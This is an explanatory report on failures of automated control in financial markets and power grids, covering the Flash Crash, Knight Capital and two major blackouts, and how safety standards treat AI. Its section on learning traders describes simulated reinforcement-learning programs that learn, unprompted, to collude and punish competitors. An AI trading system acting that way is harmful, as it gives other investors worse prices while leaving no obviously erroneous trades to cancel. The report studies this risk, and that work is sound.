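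At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and within ten minutes the contract had regained its earlier price.

Individual shares kept falling for slightly longer. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved unusually far, so that staff could check the data. Pausing was a sensible safe state for each firm, but when many firms paused at once, the market lost its buyers. Some of the remaining sell orders were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder offers at absurd prices such as one cent, which market makers had posted only to meet a formal duty to quote.

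### The dispute over causes

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), rejected the emphasis on the large seller. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was selling. The second figure is weak evidence against that emphasis, because the program's rule kept its share near 9% however much damage it did.

High-frequency traders were also suspected of causing the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared that day with the three before it and found that these traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. This makes a malfunction or a sudden change of strategy less likely. Their programs may still have contributed, since trading that is normally harmless can do damage in extreme market conditions.

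Arbitrageurs normally buy where a price is low and sell the same thing where it is higher, so a large seller in one market can reach buyers in others. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) found suggestive evidence that these links between markets broke down, leaving the seller dependent on local buyers.

In 2015 the US government also blamed the crash on Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London. He was "spoofing", which meant placing large orders that he planned to cancel, to give a false impression of supply. His program kept its sell orders a few price steps away from the best offer and moved them whenever the market moved. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), these orders made up 20–29% of all the sell orders in the E-mini book, and Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance. But he had no way of knowing whether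 the crash would have happened without him, and the program's orders were gone by 2:40, just before the steepest fall.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined every change to the order book, down to the millisecond. They found that imbalances as deep in the book as Sarao's had little or no relationship to later prices, and considered it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. Their results fit the official explanation that a large, badly executed sale in an already unsettled market caused it. They were less sure that the pause alone ended the fall. Reports of trades in a major index fund had been arriving later and later, and the recovery also coincided with the moment the data feed began to label them as delayed.

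The official explanation still seems the best supported, but the dispute may never end completely, because researchers can't see the private algorithms that were running that day or rerun the market without Sarao or without the sell program.

Knight's failure is easier to learn from than the Flash Crash because it began inside one firm, which could have caught it. In the Flash Crash, the sell program followed its formula, the high-frequency programs kept their positions small, and the systems that paused did so at thresholds their owners had chosen, so no firm could have found the problem by testing its own software. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a system failure, and this system had no single owner who could test it as a whole.

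### What AI does in trading today

Neither event depended on a machine-learning component. Such components are now common in finance, although surveys provide more information about how many firms use AI than about how many orders it decides. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of firms were using AI, but this figure included banks and insurers and covered every kind of use. Only 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions. A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes consultation report on AI in capital markets* (2025) reports that IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, found that firms increasingly use AI to support decisions, including in algorithmic trading.

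Firms now report using generative AI and agents more widely than older kinds of machine learning, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*. Most of this work is still internal, and four of the five most common uses are in the back office. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, reported in late 2025 that its members used generative AI mostly to summarise documents and extract information from them.

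Back-office work includes software engineering, and Knight's disaster began with a software installation. An agent that writes or installs trading code could cause a similar failure without placing an order itself. It could also prevent one, for example by noticing that a server still had the old code.

Regulators worry more about many firms' systems acting alike. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, warned in 2024 that widespread use of the same models and data could make markets move together. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is simulating this "herding" and working with other countries to understand how AI agents might affect trading. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected a parliamentary committee's accusation that it had taken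 a "wait-and-see" approach. IOSCO's May 2026 toolkit for supervisors covers agents as well as older machine learning, but it is not binding (Regulation Tomorrow, *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets*, 2026).

### Learning traders that stop competing

Trading programs could also harm a market by learning not to compete. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies this using simulations of programs that learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is already in use, for instance in a Nasdaq order type that the SEC has approved.

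A simplified example shows why traders would want to hold back. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price, and each 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1. Both pay the final price.

| A buys | B buys | Price rises by | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | $8 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | $6 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 4,000 | 3,000 | $7 | $20,000 | $15,000 |

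The first row is the competitive outcome, where neither trader can gain by changing only their own order. Both do better in the second row by buying less, but each could then gain by buying more, as A does in the third. This restraint hurts other investors because the price closes only half of the $12 gap instead of two-thirds, so anyone who sells gets less.

The simulated market was richer than this. In each round, a new asset traded and then paid out its true value. A few informed traders knew the value in advance. Other participants traded at random or responded only to the price, and a market maker set the price after seeing the total orders. Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with separate Q-learning programs. Each program kept a table with a score, Q, for every order it could place in every situation, where the situation consisted of the previous round's price and value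 and the current value. After each round, it updated one score:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and ρ sets how much future profit counts. The programs usually chose the order with the highest score but sometimes tried a random one, which they did less often over time. They could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

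The trading programs earned higher profits than they would have under competition across a wide range of settings, and they did so in two ways. One occurred when there was little random trading and many investors responded only to the price, so the last price showed fairly clearly whether anyone had traded aggressively. The programs learned to hold back after a moderate price movement and to trade aggressively after a large one. In effect, this punished any program that stopped holding back, which made restraint worthwhile.

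In noisier markets, the programs couldn't detect this from the price, but they still avoided aggressive orders because of a flaw in how they learned. When an aggressive order lost a lot of money through bad luck, its score dropped sharply. The program then rarely tried it again, so the score stayed too low. When good luck pushed a score too high, the program kept repeating the order until the score corrected itself. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and this one "artificial stupidity".

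Under both mechanisms, more collusion made it harder to trade without moving the price and made prices less accurate. Both mechanisms were stronger when there were fewer informed traders. More noise in the market weakened the first mechanism but strengthened the second, so a regulator could not count on it to restore competition.

An investor who gets a worse price loses the same amount whether or not the cause is called collusion, but the distinction matters in law. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion means a secret agreement, and so requires agreement or intent. Dou and colleagues say that antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent, and they accept that the second mechanism might not count as collusion under a stricter definition.

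The artificial conditions are a more serious reason for doubt. The simulated traders knew the asset's exact value, faced the same kind of market forever and all learned by the same simple method. Real firms use different methods, conditions change, and a new competitor can profit by trading more aggressively. Q-learning also needs a lot of training. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* discusses work from 2026 showing that newer methods can reach high prices with much less training. This weakens the objection about training, but that work concerned sellers setting prices for products. The simulations are good evidence that learning traders can collude without anyone intending it, but they don't show how often this would happen in a real market.

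### What cancelling trades can undo

Exchanges can cancel trades made at plainly wrong prices. After the Flash Crash they cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from those just before the crash. A sale at 59% below the earlier price still stood. Cancellation could also hurt traders who had done nothing wrong. If a trader bought shares at a very low price and resold them at a normal one, the exchange could cancel only the purchase, and the trader would have to buy the shares again at full price. Traders who fear this have a reason to stop buying during a crash, when buyers are most needed.

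Knight got little help from the exchanges, which cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks, those whose prices had moved by at least 30%. Cancelling the rest would have shifted Knight's losses onto people who had traded with it in good faith, many of whom had probably traded again since. Knight survived only because a group of investors put in $400 million within days and took most of the company in return. It merged with one of them, the trading firm GETCO, the following July.

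If Knight had collapsed before settlement, the clearing house would have had to take over its trades and close them out. Any loss beyond Knight's own deposits could have fallen on the other member firms. Knight was rescued, but its trading still affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading, and the SEC noted that some investors got worse prices as a result and others got better ones. Circuit breakers, order limits and kill switches can stop such a fault sooner, but they don't reverse the trades already made.

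Collusion among trading systems that learn would be even harder to undo. Each trade would take place at a plausible price, slightly worse than it should have been, so an exchange would have no obviously erroneous trades to cancel.

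## What happens when control of a power grid fails

During the Flash Crash, buyers returned after an exchange paused trading for five seconds, but a power grid cannot be paused. Its wires store almost no energy, so power stations and batteries must supply electricity at the moment customers use it. A large mismatch between supply and demand can cause harm within seconds.

### Frequency and voltage

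Conventional power stations use heavy rotating generators that turn in step with each other and produce alternating current, at 60 cycles a second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. If customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the difference comes from the generators' rotational energy, so the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If customers draw less, the frequency rises. Dispatchers, who run a grid from its control room, can therefore use the frequency to tell whether supply matches demand.

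A standard approximation gives the speed of the change:

change in frequency per second = *f* × *P* / (2 × *H* × *C*)

Here *f* is the normal frequency, *P* is the surplus of power (negative for a shortage) and *C* is the capacity of the running generators. *H* is the number of seconds the generators could supply that capacity from the energy of their rotation alone. Suppose a 60-hertz grid has 50,000 megawatts (MW) of generators running, *H* is 4 seconds and a 1,000 MW power station fails. The frequency starts to fall at 0.15 hertz per second. If nothing responded, it would take just over three seconds to reach 59.5 hertz, where some North American grids start cutting off customers automatically.

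Voltage is controlled more locally. It depends on reactive power, which the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes as the energy that creates electric and magnetic fields in and around equipment. Motors, transformers and heavily loaded power lines consume reactive power, while lightly loaded lines produce it. Voltage sags and eventually collapses if there is too little, and rises until it risks damaging the insulation if there is too much. Because reactive power doesn't travel far on heavily loaded lines, a surplus in one region may not help another.

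### Relays, automatic controls and dispatchers

Much of the work of keeping a grid running happens too fast for people, who deal with the slower problems.

| Time available | What or who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 seconds | Protection relays | Disconnect a line or machine with a short circuit |
| Up to a few seconds | Controls on each generator | Adjust its power and voltage |
| Up to a few seconds | Automatic load shedding | Cuts off blocks of customers to prevent a total collapse |
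| Seconds to minutes | Automatic generation control | Adjusts selected power stations to follow demand |
| Minutes to half an hour | Dispatchers | Change power stations' output, switch lines, cut off customers |
| Hours to days | Planners | Forecast demand and decide which power stations to start |

A relay applies a fixed rule to measurements at its own location to protect the equipment next to it. This usually protects the grid too, because a short circuit left connected disrupts the grid around it. But if many relays disconnect healthy equipment at once, they can bring down the grid. Trading programs did something similar in the Flash Crash, when each paused to protect its own firm.

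### The N-1 rule

Dispatchers can't react within a tenth of a second to a lost line, so they prepare for the loss beforehand. The N-1 rule requires a grid with *N* elements (lines, transformers and generators) to keep working after the sudden loss of any one of them.

Suppose two identical lines feed a city, and each can safely carry 100 MW. If the city draws 160 MW, each line carries 80 MW, which is within its limit. But if lightning disables one, the other has to carry all 160 MW. It overheats, its relay disconnects it, and the city loses power. Under the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to keep working after the loss of any one component, the two lines may carry only a combined 100 MW. The city has to get the other 60 MW elsewhere, perhaps from a nearby power station.

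With three such lines, the limit is 200 MW, since any two could carry 100 MW each. After one line fails, the dispatchers have to prepare for losing another. Under North American rules, they had at most 30 minutes to reduce the total flow on the two remaining lines to 100 MW.

Real grids have thousands of lines, and the flow divides among all the available paths according to their impedance, a measure of how strongly each opposes the current. Dispatchers therefore need computers to work out the effects of losing a line. A program called a state estimator first uses measurements to reconstruct the grid's current condition. Contingency analysis then simulates the loss of each element separately and lists the losses that would overload something else.

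### The North American blackout of 14 August 2003

At 14:14 the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, which ran the grid in northern Ohio. The software was supposed to alert dispatchers whenever a line disconnected or a reading passed a limit. It stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up unprocessed. The system had no way to warn the dispatchers that its alarms had failed, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

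FirstEnergy had a backup server, but the same fault disabled it. When the main server failed at 14:41, the alarm software moved automatically to the backup while still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds sometimes took 59 seconds. The servers had paged FirstEnergy's IT staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. Its diagnostics showed every process running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. They didn't check with the dispatchers, and the alarms were still frozen.

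Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines serving the Cleveland and Akron area touched trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. They disconnected at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41, while carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, so none was overloaded by that measure. The grid had met the N-1 rule until the first line disconnected. The dispatchers then had 30 minutes to reduce the flows, but the second line failed after 26.

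FirstEnergy's operators did nothing in that time because they didn't know they had lost a line, even though people outside the company kept phoning with clues. American Electric Power, the neighbouring utility, had called at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, and it called again at 15:19. FirstEnergy's dispatcher replied that he had no alarms and saw no problem. Staff at a nuclear power station reported voltage spikes. A dispatcher didn't tell the IT staff that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers" until 15:42.

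Other safeguards failed separately. FirstEnergy's contingency analysis was probably running, but nobody consulted it that afternoon. The state estimator at the regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), couldn't produce a valid result because its model didn't include a line outage elsewhere in Ohio. Another MISO tool still modeled the first line FirstEnergy lost as in service, so it predicted no overload.

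With the three big lines out of service, their power shifted to smaller ones, which heated up, sagged and began to fail as well. At 16:05:57 a relay disconnected a fourth big line, Sammis–Star, although the line had touched nothing and had no fault. The relay divided the line's voltage by its current and took a low result as a sign of a short circuit, which makes voltage collapse and current soar. According to the investigators' model, the line was carrying about 120% of its rated current at about 91% of normal voltage, so the result was about three-quarters of its value at rated load. That was low enough for the relay, working as designed, to treat the overload as a distant short circuit.

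The Task Force concluded that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line disconnected could have prevented the wider blackout. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme to do so, and its dispatchers didn't try. After that, it was too late for anyone to stop the cascade. Relays of the same type disconnected more overloaded lines, and power surged around Lake Erie to reach Michigan and Ohio. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down. The cascade stopped where denser networks absorbed the swings, or where an area that had split off had enough generation for its own customers, as most of New England did.

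The blackout hit an area with about 50 million people, and some parts of the United States had no power for four days. Estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion. Anderson and Bell (2012) found about 90 more deaths in New York City than expected from the season, weather and long-term trends. Accidental deaths rose by 122% and deaths from disease by 25%.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

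The 2003 blackout developed over about two hours, but the one in Spain and Portugal took less than 90 seconds. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate it. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls it the most severe in Europe in over 20 years and the first in which high voltage drove the cascade.

In the half hour before the collapse, power swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Dispatchers in Spain and France calmed the swings by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting lines within Spain. Both steps reduced the load on the lines, so the lines produced more reactive power and the voltage rose. The voltage was still within limits at 12:32.

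ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describe the sequence of events that followed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltages rise as large wind and solar plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 MW |
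| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, with 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

Each step made the next more likely because of how the plants handled reactive power. Spanish rules required plants to absorb it in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Suppose a solar plant produces 100 MW and absorbs 10 units of reactive power. If it cuts its output to 50 MW, it absorbs only 5 units, and the other 5 raise the voltage nearby. If it disconnects, it absorbs none, and all 10 units raise the voltage. The voltage then reaches the level at which another plant disconnects.

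Spain's grid had little room for voltage to rise. Its main grid could operate at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in most of Europe, but plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Some plants disconnected earlier because their owners had set the thresholds too low, and some disconnected without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Small rooftop solar systems, which grid operators could not monitor or control, also disconnected.

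The remedies were too slow or too weak. Shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, could have lowered the voltage, but Spanish dispatchers connected them by hand. They had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the swings briefly lowered the voltage, and only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. Bialek (2026) points out that the rise in voltage was not unexpected. He adds that only ten conventional power stations were providing fast voltage support, that few of them were in the south, and that some delivered less than the rules required without penalty.

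Automatic load shedding also worked as designed in both countries but didn't help. Its designers had planned for a shortage of power and a falling frequency, so it disconnected customers. That is the right response to a shortage, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. According to the panel's simulations, more rotating generators would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid, but a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

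Portugal restored its grid shortly after midnight and Spain by about 4 a.m. Officials attributed eight deaths to the blackout, half of them to fires or to carbon monoxide from substitutes for grid power, such as generators. The full toll was probably higher. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a 95% interval of 28 to 300, and found no clear increase in Portugal. The Spanish excess was no longer clear over a full week, perhaps because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, had earlier estimated a similar 147 excess deaths in Spain, but their interval of −35 to 330 included zero.

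AI had no part in the 2003 blackout, and the European panel names no AI system among the causes of the 2025 blackout. FirstEnergy's alarm program was conventional software, and the Spanish plants disconnected at thresholds that people had set. The panel's main technical recommendations are that shunt reactors switch automatically and that generators respond directly to voltage, neither of which requires AI.

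### What AI does in grid operation today

Grid operators use AI mainly to forecast. In November 2024 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the continent's reliability standards, published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC described a surge of research and new products while the grid was becoming more complex. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, was cautious about its own trials. PJM saw enormous potential in the technology but did not expect to realise it overnight.

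The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two machine-learning forecasting tools already in use. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts the demand of large customers that can change their consumption quickly. Both forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead, and update every hour. The main forecast is the average of seven models, and ERCOT uses a separate neural network for some extreme weather.

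ERCOT was also developing a tool to find errors in market prices. Most of these errors came from wrong data entering the program that decides how much each power station should produce. ERCOT's existing checks use fixed rules, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. Neither the forecasting tools nor this one switches a line or changes a power station's output directly.

Screening contingencies is a natural next use because the number of cases grows quickly. A grid with 10,000 elements has 10,000 possible single losses and almost 50 million possible pairs. ERCOT limits the scope of its real-time studies because the calculations take too long. A learned model could estimate much faster which cases look dangerous, and the conventional program could then calculate those properly. ERCOT listed faster studies of this kind as a potential use, along with tracing the source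 of power swings like those in Spain.

Dispatchers may also use language models for advice. The US laboratory NREL proposed one called eGridGPT for control rooms. ERCOT suggests that such a model could sift measurements during an emergency and recommend which customers to cut off. But it warns that language models lack safety guardrails and training data from the field, and that their probabilistic output limits how far anyone can rely on them in critical applications. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), published by the same laboratory under its new name, NLR, lists habits that a reliable control room needs, including a reluctance to oversimplify and deference to people with specialised knowledge. A model that gives a fluent answer to every question could weaken both habits, especially if dispatchers depend on it.

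ERCOT gives several reasons for slow adoption. Much of its data is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to access, and few of its staff have training in machine learning. Security standards restrict its use of cloud computing. Engineers are also reluctant to trust recommendations that nobody can explain.

### Reinforcement learning for emergencies

Letting a learned program act in a grid emergency is still a research topic. Researchers usually use reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the simulated traders. The program observes voltages and frequencies on a simulated grid, then tries actions such as disconnecting some customers. It scores well if the grid recovers and loses points for every customer it disconnects. After many simulated emergencies, it may learn to respond to the situation better than a fixed threshold would. ERCOT lists frequency control, voltage control and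 restoration after a blackout as possible uses of reinforcement learning in the industry, but not among its own current uses.

AI control is attractive because grid failures can require a fast, well-timed response. Cutting 1,500 MW of demand at the right time would have prevented the 2003 blackout in most of the north-east, and Spain needed the right response faster than a dispatcher could give it.

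A program can't practise blackouts on a real grid, so it learns whatever the simulator contains. The 2003 blackout was so complex that its investigators doubted anyone could ever completely prove an explanation of the cascade's fastest stages. A simulator built before April 2025 might well have assumed that Spanish plants would stay connected up to the required voltage, and might have left out the rooftop systems. A program trained on it could have learned to cut off customers in response to a sudden loss of generation, the same mistake that was already built into the automatic load shedding. Conventional controls have the same weakness, but engineers can read the threshold and see which emergency it was meant for.

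### From a wrong output to a physical failure

A wrong forecast can cause outages indirectly, by leading planners to leave the grid unprepared. Suppose a model predicts that batteries will hold 8,000 megawatt-hours at sunset, when solar power fades. Planners count on 4,000 MW from them for two hours and decide not to start gas plants that need several hours to warm up. If the batteries hold only half that much energy, they run out after one hour. If reserve power stations can't cover the whole gap, the grid's frequency falls and automatic load shedding disconnects customers.

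This sort of error usually leaves some time for correction. An hourly update should show the batteries falling short, and dispatchers can then buy power from neighbours or ask large customers to use less. An error is dangerous when it appears late, on a day when every neighbour is also short of power. Averaging several models helps if they make different mistakes, but it helps much less in weather that is missing from all their training data, since they may all be wrong in the same direction.

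A missed contingency is harder to notice. If a screening model wrongly marks the loss of a line as harmless, the conventional program never calculates its effects. The dispatchers leave the flows as they are because everything on their screens is within limits, as with the two lines carrying 80 MW each. The error has no effect until that line fails, perhaps months later, and then the relays disconnect whatever becomes overloaded. Something similar happened without AI in 2003, when PJM and American Electric Power did not expect the overload on the third line because their contingency analysis covered too few of FirstEnergy's lines.

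AI could make such gaps rarer by letting operators examine more cases, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether it does. Dangerous losses are rare, so a model that never flagged one would still score well, as with the tool for predicting hospital admissions. The useful measure is the share of dangerous cases the model catches, particularly on days when the grid is under strain. Operators could estimate this by running the slow calculation on a random sample of the cases the model dismissed, although the sample would have to be large.

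## The case for keeping learned components out of safety functions

When a model misses a dangerous contingency, relays that don't depend on it can still protect power lines from damage. Some functional safety engineers would make this a general rule and keep learned components out of safety functions altogether. They would still let AI forecast, schedule and advise. But they think the component that ultimately prevents harm should be simple enough for people to specify, analyse and test completely, which rules out learned components however well they perform on average.

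### How functional safety works under IEC 61508

Engineers start with a hazard analysis, in which they list what could go wrong, how often and how badly. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) uses a pressure vessel as an example of the resulting protection. Sensors measure the pressure, a safety controller compares it with a limit, and a valve shuts off the flow if the pressure is too high.

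The next step is to allocate a SIL. Suppose the vessel's ordinary control system lets the pressure rise too far once in 10 years, and the owner will tolerate a burst once in 50,000 years. The protection may fail at most once in 5,000 times it has to act. If a mechanical relief valve fails one time in 100, the shutdown function can fail one time in 50, or 2%. SIL 1 covers failure probabilities from 1% to 10% for functions that act only rarely, so it is enough here.

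This arithmetic works only if the layers fail independently. If the control system and the shutdown function share a sensor, one bad reading can both cause the pressure to rise and hide the rise. Engineers therefore separate safety functions from ordinary control. AECL removed this kind of protection from the Therac-25. Finally, somebody who didn't build the system assesses it. An independent person may be enough at SIL 1, while SIL 4 calls for an independent organisation.

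Errors in the control system still matter when the safety functions are separate from it. Suppose the owner installs a learned controller that saves energy but lets the pressure rise too far once every two years. The protection as a whole must now fail no more than once in 25,000 times, and the shutdown function no more than once in 250, or 0.4%, which falls in the SIL 2 band. The existing shutdown function may no longer be reliable enough, even though it hasn't changed.

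### Why learned components are hard to specify and test

An engineer can specify a simple relay in one sentence, such as "open the line if the current stays above 1,000 amperes for half a second". She can test it just above and just below each limit, check what happens if the sensor fails, and read every branch of the program.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC examined how far this approach applies to AI in a joint technical report, TR 5469. ISO/IEC (2024) point out that training data takes the place of a specification, so engineers can't trace a behaviour back to an individual requirement. In ordinary software, engineers can usually add a protection against one hazard and test it separately, but adding training examples of one hazard to a neural network may also change its response to other hazards.

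Learned components are also harder to test, for a related reason. The structure of ordinary code roughly matches the structure of the problem, so engineers can choose tests that cover both, but most learned models lack this match. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, similarly says that deep learning systems are hard to evaluate fully because it is impossible to describe them in full.

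Randomness is only part of the problem with learned components. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, notes in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that safety arguments traditionally rely on proving that a system behaves deterministically. Many trained networks are deterministic, meaning they give the same output every time for the same input, but engineers still can't work out beforehand how a network will respond to an input nobody has tried.

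This also means that the argument applies to components too complex to analyse, rather than to all learned components. A model with two fitted coefficients gets its behaviour from data, but an engineer can plot it and check it. Most of the learned components that anyone would want to use are too complex to analyse.

### AI in IEC 61508 and TR 5469

A table of software techniques in the second edition of IEC 61508 (2010) rates "artificial intelligence / fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2 to SIL 4. Braband and Schäbe explain in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that this entry concerns AI that corrects faults in the control system while it runs. That would make the system unpredictable. Some readers take the entry as a ban on AI, but it doesn't directly address a learned model that carries out the control function itself, which would be a feature of the design.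 Engineers can also use a "not recommended" technique if they justify it to the assessor.

Braband, of Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, would treat a learned model's errors like random hardware failures and assign them part of the permitted failure rate, rather than exclude such models. An assessor would have to check that the model suits the problem and that its training data represents real conditions. Their own example shows how hard this could be. The statistician Francis Anscombe constructed four small datasets with almost identical summary statistics. A straight line fits one of them properly, but another follows a curve and a third contains an outlier, so a model can score well overall and still be the wrong one.

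TR 5469 has a more detailed scheme, which grades AI by its role.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make decisions automatically | A model that decides when to trip a line |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, makes no automatic decisions | A model that diagnoses faults in the safety system |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | A tool that generates or checks its code |
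| C | Outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A controller that changes how often the safety function must act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A forecasting model on a separate computer |

The scheme also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. Any class is acceptable at Level D, but there is no accepted way to use Class III at any other level. ISO/IEC expect deep learning models to fall mostly into Class II or III.

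TR 5469 thus only partly supports the case for exclusion. It is informative, so it sets no requirements to comply with, and it leaves room for Class II technology even at Level A1. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements but was still a committee draft in October. The first part covers AI within safety-related functions, according to the German standards body's page for it, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. The comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

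Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508's first part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), but the IEC has not yet published it. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date. The draft scope in *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a page from the British standards body BSI, covers Class I software, and Class II if engineers also follow TS 22440, but doesn't list Class III. A company that wants to put a neural network into a safety function today therefore has no finished international standard to follow. In Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), Anton Alexeev expects the topic to be ready at about the time an AI app can reliably tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones.

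### The December 2025 guidance for operational technology

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) led the work. The other seven were two more US agencies and one each from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

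They describe where AI might run using the Purdue model, a common way of dividing an industrial network into layers.

| Purdue level | Equipment | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and devices that move or switch things | Supply data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Systems that supervise one process | Early signs of equipment trouble |
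| 3 | Systems that supervise a whole site | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office work, analysis of exported data |

Predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. The agencies' entry for level 1 includes, without objection, a small model that helps maintain a safe state. Such a model is close to a safety function, if not part of one.

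They name ten risks. Sensor data may be poor, and a model may become less accurate as the plant changes. AI is hard to connect to older equipment. It also makes the whole system more complex and is difficult to explain, so faults take longer to find and auditors may not get the records they need. False alarms can distract operators or cause needless shutdowns. Operators who rely on AI may miss whatever it misses and lose the skill to run equipment by hand. Attackers can manipulate the model or its data.

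The last risk is that AI can be unreliable. In official guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that it can make up plausible but false information, and they conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". The case against a small model that classifies vibration readings is weaker, because the smaller model has one task and engineers can at least define its inputs and outputs.

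The agencies also point out that developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same question can get different answers. A correct answer in one test is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer correctly next time.

The agencies recommend several fallbacks:

- Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control.
- Owners should set thresholds at which a system stops using AI, for example when its outputs become too inaccurate.
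- AI should have only limited active control of equipment without a person in the loop.
- Emergency procedures should cover the new ways the system can fail, including how to bypass or replace the AI.

The agencies also prefer designs that send data from the OT network to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. These recommendations are voluntary, and the agencies acknowledge that current AI standards are mostly written for office IT.

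### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) allows learned components in safety functions but classifies many of them as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, document the system, keep logs, make human oversight possible and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

In critical infrastructure, the EU AI Act's high-risk list covers AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A model that trips power lines to protect them would almost certainly qualify. The Act's recitals describe safety components as directly protecting infrastructure or people without being necessary for the system to function. An ordinary demand forecast therefore probably doesn't qualify, even though a bad one can lead to load shedding.

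The EU AI Act also treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess that device. This would include AI in a pacemaker, since pacemakers belong to the highest risk class of medical devices. Providers of AI for power grids can assess their own compliance, which is a weaker check than IEC 61508 requires at the higher safety integrity levels.

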